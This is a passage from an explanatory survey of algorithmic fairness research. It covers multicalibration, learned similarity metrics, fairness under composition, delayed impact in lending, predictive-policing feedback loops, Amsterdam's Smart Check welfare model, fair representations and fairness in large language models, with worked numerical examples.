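Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues independently developed a similar idea for risk scores in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood are certain to repay a loan and half are certain not to. If a bank gives them all a score of 0.5, its scores are calibrated for the neighbourhood, but they hurt the borrowers who would repay, even if their records would have identified them. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated, within a tolerance, in every group of a large class. If the class includes people with good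 records, the bank has to score them separately.

The algorithm works by repeated correction:

1. Give everyone a prediction of 0.5.
2. Choose a group and a predicted value, and find the group's members whose prediction is close to that value. Skip them if there are too few.
3. Compare their average prediction with the share of them who have the outcome.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all these predictions by the gap.
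5. Repeat until no group and value show a gap that large.

The groups overlap, so a correction for one group can spoil the calibration of another. The process must still end eventually, because every correction makes the predictions more accurate overall.

For example, take 1,000 borrowers. One group contains 100 people with a prediction of 0.5, of whom 70 repay. The gap is 0.2, so the algorithm raises their predictions to 0.7. Their mean squared error falls from 0.25 to

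0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

They are a tenth of the population, so the overall error falls by 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. In general, correcting a gap of *δ* for a share *s* of the population lowers the error by *sδ*². With everyone at 0.5, the error starts at 0.25, and it cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 62 corrections of this size.

The maximum number of corrections depends on the tolerance and the minimum group size, but not on the number of groups. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Finding a gap is the slow step because, in the worst case, it is as hard as weak agnostic learning.

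The algorithm may also fit chance patterns, because it chooses later corrections based on earlier ones from the same sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with techniques from differential privacy, a method for controlling how much an answer reveals about the data behind it.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that correcting an existing model to make it multicalibrated can raise its squared error only slightly, and that any large change to its predictions is an improvement. Equalising error rates across subgroups comes with no such guarantee, as the crime data showed.

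A designer still has to choose between the two approaches, since the impossibility theorem also applies to subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with an example from weather forecasting. For each of ten days, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are as good as they could be, yet the two dry days in A were given an 80% chance of rain, while the eight dry days in B were given 20%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see no discrimination in this difference, because nobody could have picked out the dry days beforehand.

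The defence depends on sound records, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not deal with unfair data. A multicalibrated predictor of arrests would reproduce differences in policing for every group in the class.

Multicalibration later proved useful beyond fairness. In 2021 Dwork and colleagues linked it to outcome indistinguishability, which requires that no test in a given class can distinguish real outcomes from ones simulated using the predictor's probabilities. In 2022 Gopalan and colleagues showed that a single multicalibrated predictor can serve users who weigh mistakes differently, a property they called omniprediction. Each user can turn the predictor's scores into decisions that are about as good, under that user's own weighting, as those of the best model in a given class.

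The practical benefit of multicalibration over ordinary training is less clear. Hansen and colleagues tested it on tabular, image and language data in 2024 and found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well multicalibrated already. The extra corrections could help models that started out poorly calibrated.

### Who chooses the groups

Chouldechova and Roth thought this approach promising but asked who would decide which groups count. Kearns and colleagues build groups only from protected traits. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow any sufficiently large group that a limited computation can pick out of the data, even if it involves no sensitive trait. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of clothing style, which may be innocuous by itself but, combined with race or gender, may mark a group that needs protection. A wider class of groups would cover that case but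 require more data and a harder search. Those requirements can be calculated, but someone still has to decide which groups deserve protection.

Their other reservation was that the guarantee still holds only on average, though over much smaller groups. In the loan example, all 100 people get a score of 0.7, including the 70 who will repay. If no group in the class separates those 70 from the other 30, the scores are already calibrated, and the guarantee does nothing more for the 70. Multicalibration guarantees accurate average predictions for the groups a person belongs to, which is stronger than ordinary calibration but doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for that person.

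### Learning who is similar

The other line of work starts from Dwork and colleagues' individual rule, which allows two people's chances to differ by no more than the distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between them. The survey covers three attempts to make this rule more practical.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assume that a panel of experts can estimate the distance for a random sample of pairs. The estimates may be noisy as long as they are right on average. No sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, so Kim and colleagues require it on average over many sets of pairs, such as all pairs of a qualified Black applicant and a qualified white one. For every such set,

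average of |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)| ≤ average of *d*(*x*, *y*) + *τ*,

where *τ* is a small tolerance. Doubling the number of sets adds only a fixed amount to the number of estimates needed.

This guarantee means little unless the sets are fine-grained. If one racial group has better credit on average than another, the average distance between them is large. A requirement on the groups as a whole would then let a lender favour everyone in the first group over everyone in the second, including unqualified people over qualified ones.

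When a set contains mostly similar pairs, the average rule protects many individuals. For example, if the average distance and *τ* are both 0.01, at least 80% of the pairs must satisfy Dwork and colleagues' rule to within 0.1, though the rest may not.

*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) requires less of the human. Its overseer "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot quantify it. In each round, a lender's algorithm assigns a few applicants their chances of getting a loan, and the overseer points out every pair whose chances differ too much. The algorithm learns the metric from these complaints while it continues to lend.

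Gillen and colleagues proved a limit on the number of significant violations that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million at most doubles it. Their proof relies on the strong assumption that the overseer's judgments exactly match a Mahalanobis distance. Such a distance gives fixed weights to differences in applicants' features and to combinations of those differences, so it might not fit an overseer who thinks that income matters only for large loans.

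In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018), Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona instead assumed that the metric is known and asked whether a classifier that is fair to the people in its training data will also be fair to new people. It will be approximately fair, in that the rule holds with an extra slack of *ε* for all but a small share *ε* of new pairs. The sample has to grow roughly as 1/*ε*⁴, so halving *ε* requires about 16 times as many people.

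The exceptions can be concentrated on a few people. With *ε* at 1%, a classifier could be unfair to about one person in 200 relative to everyone else and still meet the guarantee. According to Gillen and colleagues, Rothblum and Yona also showed that some metrics make learning computationally hard even where ordinary learning is easy.

### Judges who follow no consistent metric

All three approaches assume that a correct metric exists and that the algorithm has some direct access to it. Chouldechova and Roth asked whether the methods could work with people whose judgments don't fit any metric. Two papers soon gave largely positive mathematical answers.

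Roth co-wrote one of them, *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019). In this framework, people see pairs of individuals and choose one of four answers for each pair: treat the two alike, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. A person's answers need not be consistent with each other or with other people's. The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps violations of these judgments below a chosen level. Jung and colleagues proved that this is computationally no harder than ordinary learning, and that with enough data the results carry over to new people.

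They tried the method on 43 undergraduates, using the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with no information about later arrests, and marked the pairs they thought should be treated equally. The students produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 each.

The students' ideas of fairness reduced accuracy by widely different amounts. The most accurate classifier had an error rate of 32%, and the strictest constraints raised this to 50%, no better than a coin toss. The number of constraints explained only part of the variation. For students who had each marked about 16 pairs, the classifiers' error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points at the same tolerance.

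When Jung and colleagues pooled all the constraints, they could keep the lowest error while violating the average constraint by only about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. But the algorithm could override any of the students' judgments, and it overrode those that conflicted most with predicting recorded arrests. A student who discounted the criminal records of Black defendants because of heavier policing could easily have had their judgments overridden. The experiment also used students instead of defendants or others whom COMPAS affects, and it measured results on the training data. Jung and colleagues say that the experiment should not guide changes to COMPAS.

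In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020) removed most of the assumptions about Gillen and colleagues' overseer, whom they call an auditor. The auditor names just one unfair pair per round and can measure distance with any function that is never negative and is the same in both directions. So Alice can be close to Bob and Bob close to Carol while Alice is far from Carol, which no true metric allows if the gap is large enough. The auditor's standard can also change from round to round.

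Under these conditions, the number of rounds with a violation grows roughly as the square root of the total number of rounds. If the constant were 1, there would be about 100 such rounds in 10,000 and 1,000 in a million, so their share would fall from 1% to 0.1%. This growth is much faster than the logarithmic growth in Gillen and colleagues' result, but the guarantee does not depend on guessing the form of the metric.

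Bechavod and colleagues also proved a guarantee for new people when applicants arrive at random. After *T* rounds, the average of the algorithm's policies is approximately fair to all but a share of pairs that shrinks as 1/*T*^(1/4). At 10,000 rounds, again taking the constant as 1, up to 10% of pairs fall outside the guarantee.

The algorithm's accuracy approaches that of the best policy that satisfies the auditor in every round, but an erratic auditor can also make that policy inaccurate. If the auditor objects to nearly every difference in treatment, the only such policy may be to give everyone almost the same chance. The method can handle inconsistent judgments, but it can't always satisfy them and still predict accurately.

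Relying on a single auditor also raises the question of whose judgment should count. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) extends the approach to schemes that combine reports from several auditors, and gives efficient algorithms for when the learner, like most lenders, sees only some of the outcomes.

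## Open problems: changing conditions, biased data and exploration

The definitions so far apply to one classifier that makes one round of decisions about a fixed set of people. Chouldechova and Roth's other four open problems concern changing conditions, biased data, data prepared for other people to use, and systems that learn while they make decisions.

### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

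Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that an advertising platform can be unfair even if each advertiser treats similar people similarly. This can happen, for example, when an employer and a grocery delivery service compete for the only advertising slot on a web page.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, so the employer bids for each of them with probability 50%. Ana buys far more groceries, so a grocery service bids for her with probability 80% and for Ben with probability 20%. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For any tie-breaking rule, some pair of individually fair advertisers produces an unfair result.

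Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to pick an advertiser at random and let only that advertiser decide whether to use the slot. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement with probability 25%. However, the slot is empty more often, rising from 10% to 35% of the time for Ana and from 40% to 65% for Ben.

Unfairness is easier to predict when decisions are made in sequence. Chouldechova and Roth cite work by Bower and colleagues on hiring pipelines, where applicants must pass every stage. Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, then hires 50% of the men and 40% of the women it interviewed. At each stage, women's selection rate is 0.8 times men's. So it hires 16 women and 25 men, a ratio of 0.64. After five such stages, the ratio would be 0.33.

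Chouldechova and Roth want a definition of fairness whose guarantee weakens gradually as systems are combined. Differential privacy has that property, which lets engineers design the parts of a private system separately. Most of the fairness definitions they review lack this property, so an auditor has to test the whole system.

### Lending rules that can lower credit scores

Decisions also change the people they affect. A college that lowers its admission standard for a disadvantaged group may raise the group's qualifications over time, because more children grow up with educated parents and more students see a reason to prepare. But *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that in lending, a rule meant to help a group can also harm it.

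In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it profits only when that chance is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit refuses some people whom a loan would help, such as an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying, whose expected gain is about 19 points. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying lowers their score by 15 points on average.

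Liu and colleagues applied this model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When the bank had to lend to Black and white applicants at equal rates, it lent to so many Black applicants who were unlikely to repay that the group's average score fell. Black people made up only 18% of the simulated population, so the bank lost less by lending more to them than by refusing many white applicants. When the bank instead had to equalize false negative rates, the group's average score did not fall.

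The result depends on the bank's costs. When a default cost ten times the profit on a repaid loan, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule caused harm. Liu and colleagues also proved that neither rule is better in every population, and that requiring equal false negative rates can make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit. The model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

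Chouldechova and Roth judged most models of this kind "brittle to the specific modeling assumptions made". They thought the models showed that long-run effects matter but gave little reliable guidance on what to do about them.

One response is to learn the effects from data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that needs only past records of what happened to people, not a formula for how decisions affect them later. Such records may not exist for a new kind of decision.

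Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer lending policy eventually benefits the bank too. On past data, giving more weight to fairness usually costs the bank money. But under Liu and colleagues' figures, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, the bank's break-even point, gains an average of 30 credit score points from a loan and may return as a more profitable customer.

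Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if disadvantaged applicants cost the bank less after it lends to them at the break-even point than after it refuses them, some greater weight on fairness is better for both sides than a very small one. This result holds when fairness means helping the worst-off group. When fairness means equalising the groups, the bank's gain on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss on the advantaged one.

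They also found that a bank that counts only prediction errors can appear to improve because its applicants have become less qualified. The conclusions depend on how much repayment helps and default hurts, so Chouldechova and Roth's criticism still applies, though the conditions are now explicit.

### How predictive policing misleads itself

A predictive policing program may learn from crimes found by the patrols it directed. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one such program, PredPol, on drug crime in Oakland, using a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. The program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the true pattern of drug crime.

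Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this with a simple model:

1. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball and returns it, and an officer patrols the area of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

If crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, so patrols don't reliably settle at an even split. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%, because B gains balls slightly faster per visit and each added ball makes further visits to B more likely.

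Crimes reported by residents help reduce the bias, because they enter the data regardless of where police patrol. Suppose crime rates are 10% in area A and 30% in area B, so A should get 25% of patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, A gets about 18% if reports and patrol findings carry equal weight, and about 5% if reports carry a tenth of the total weight.

Their correction adjusts the number of crimes found in each area for how heavily the police patrol it. If officers find eight crimes on 80 visits to A and two on 20 visits to B, the raw count is four times as high in A, but the rate per visit is 10% in both. The correction works in the model because officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they make arrests more readily in one area, the adjusted figures are still biased. Chouldechova and Roth note that the real relationship between crime, policing and arrests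 is often unknown and hard to infer from data.

### When a fairness rule improves accuracy

Correcting biased records usually requires knowing how they are biased. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) found an exception. Under certain conditions, training on biased records while requiring equal false negative rates across groups produces the classifier that is best on the true outcomes. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma (2023) extended this result to more kinds of data and bias.

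In an invented example, a majority and a minority group each have 50 applicants with strong credit histories, of whom 40 would repay a loan, and 50 with weak histories, of whom 10 would. The records wrongly list half of the minority's good borrowers as defaulters, regardless of credit history. Only 20 of the 50 strong minority applicants then appear to repay, so a lender that minimises errors against these records refuses every minority applicant.

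If false negative rates must be equal, the lender can refuse everyone in the minority only by refusing everyone in the majority too. The best choice under this constraint is to lend to strong applicants in both groups.

| | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal false negative rates | 72.5% | 80% |

A lender with only the records would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by five points, when it actually raises accuracy by 15. Chouldechova and Roth had observed that the drawbacks of correcting data are visible immediately, while the benefits depend on a belief about what unbiased data would look like.

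The example works because the errors affect strong and weak applicants alike, and because the most accurate rule is also fair on the true outcomes. If the errors had mainly affected strong applicants, equalising the recorded rates could have led the lender to choose a worse rule. Sharma's general result likewise requires the best classifier to be fair on unbiased data.

### Amsterdam's attempt to correct a biased model

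Amsterdam tried to correct a biased system in practice. Starting in 2021, it developed Smart Check, a model to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch efforts to catch benefit fraud had already harmed innocent people through biased algorithms, and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that the city was determined to avoid a repeat. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

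In 2025, MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and Trouw published an investigation based on several versions of the model and data on its evaluations of real applicants. According to a summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, early tests revealed bias and the city revised the model. In a pilot on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. The system's end date is listed in the register as September 2023.

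Amsterdam had prepared more carefully than most governments, but its revision still did not make the model fair to new applicants. The city discovered this because it checked the results of a pilot instead of relying on tests with past data. One failed pilot does not prove that such corrections never work.

### Hiding a protected trait from later users

A hospital or government that turned its data into a fair representation could share it without having to trust every user.

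The protection comes from a link between discriminating and guessing. Suppose a lender that uses the transformed data approves a share *a* of group A and a smaller share *b* of group B. Anyone could use its decisions to guess group membership, by guessing A for approved applicants and B for the rest. The guess is wrong for a share 1 − *a* of group A and a share *b* of group B. The average of these two shares is the balanced error rate, so

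*a* − *b* = 1 − 2 × balanced error rate.

If nobody can guess group membership from the data with a balanced error rate below 45%, no user of the data can approve the two groups at rates that differ by more than 10 percentage points, even if the user wants to discriminate.

It is difficult to ensure that nobody can guess the trait from the data. Designers often train a second model to guess it and alter the data until that model fails, but Chouldechova and Roth warn that a later user with a stronger model may succeed. If that user can guess the trait with a balanced error rate of 30%, the possible gap between groups rises to 40 percentage points.

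Checking features one at a time is not enough either. Suppose each person has two yes-or-no features, which always match in group A and always differ in group B. If each feature is "yes" for half of each group, neither alone reveals anything about a person's group, but together they identify it. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair alone but allow the greatest possible unfairness together.

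The main results of Lechner and colleagues are more damaging to the idea of a representation that suits every task. Chouldechova and Roth wrote that other parties could in principle use such data "without any risk of disparate outcomes", but Lechner and colleagues proved that this cannot hold for every population. For any rule that accepts some people and refuses others, there is a possible set of applicants in which it accepts everyone from one group and refuses everyone from the other. A bank's branches, for example, attract different applicants, so data that produces equal approval rates at one branch may not do so at another.

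Knowing the population in advance does not solve the problem for error rates. Suppose two tasks involve the same people, and the data allows perfect predictions for both. A user could then apply either task's rule to the other task. Lechner and colleagues proved that both misuses can have equal error rates across groups only if the groups have equal base rates in both tasks.

These proofs set a demanding standard because they require fairness whatever the user does with the data. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees for several measures of group fairness on unknown tasks, but exact guarantees only where the impossibility theorem does not apply. Lechner and colleagues explain that earlier positive results usually assumed the designer could see the population on which fairness would be measured. A representation can therefore be fair for a known population, but an auditor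 has to check it again when the applicants change.

### Learning about the people a system refuses

Lenders and parole boards see outcomes only for the people they lend to or release, so they may need to explore to discover which refusals were mistaken. For a lender, exploring means making loans it expects to lose money on.

Chouldechova and Roth describe papers by Bastani and colleagues and by Kannan and colleagues that give conditions under which a learner does not need to explore. Both papers assume that the expected outcome is a weighted sum of a person's features. Roughly, ordinary variety among applicants can then take the place of experiments. For example, if the people who get loans differ enough in income and job history, the lender can learn how much each feature matters and apply those weights to the people it refused. If they all have similar incomes, the lender learns little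 about the effect of income.

Every applicant can then get the decision that looks best at the time, which removes the conflict between treating people well and learning. But if repayment follows a different pattern among the refused applicants, the lender may still never find out.

Raghavan and colleagues confirmed in 2018 that when exploration is necessary, its burden can fall unfairly on one group. The burden on a minority can even grow when a system learns from the minority and the majority together, although the additional data speeds up learning overall. Pooling data is a common way to make up for having little data on a small group, so a designer who does this should measure the burden on each group separately.

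Chouldechova and Roth called all these results preliminary because they rely on linear models. The ethical objection to experimenting on people also remains. Valdrighi and colleagues mention the example of deciding bail by a coin flip, and observe that researchers still commonly assess fairness on fixed historical data. This avoids such experiments but leaves out anything that past decisions kept from being observed.

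### From batch classification to language models

Chouldechova and Roth complained that fairness research had concentrated on batch classification, with little work on other uses of machine learning. Their complaint is especially relevant to large language models, because one model may assess a job application, write an email and answer a medical question.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the rigorous sense of the existing definitions. Much of the argument extends the survey's open problems:

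- **Protected traits.** Developers cannot remove every sign of sex or nationality from ordinary text, and models can often infer such traits from a person's writing. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, while a doctor may need it to take sex into account.
- **Populations.** A court's risk tool serves one jurisdiction, but a language model has no fixed population in which to compare groups. Anthis and colleagues cite Lechner and colleagues' proof here.
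- **Similarity.** Individual fairness would need a similarity metric for every task.
- **Composition.** A chatbot may pass a request to an image generator, and Dwork and Ilvento's result means that testing each one separately is not enough.

The argument is strongest against certifying a model as fair for every use. A bank can still audit a language model that screens its loan applicants, as it would any other classifier. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations for particular uses. They acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new definitions might avoid the difficulties, and that nobody has measured how far real systems can satisfy the existing ones.

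Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) proposes adjusting the outputs of closed models to meet group definitions of fairness, without needing to see the models' inner workings. This suits classification but not open-ended writing. For long answers, *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares the claims in answers given to different groups and tests whether those claims differ more between groups than within them. This can detect unequal treatment, but someone still has to decide which differences are unfair.

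Such tests can also be hard to interpret. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models questions without giving them enough information to answer. Most models usually chose "unknown", which was correct but revealed little about how they would treat subgroups when they did answer. Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now design them.

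In a 2025 paper, Hanna Wallach, Chouldechova and others treat the evaluation of generative systems as a problem of social-science measurement. They argue that evaluators should define a concept such as stereotyping precisely before choosing a test for it, so that people can dispute the definition separately from the test.
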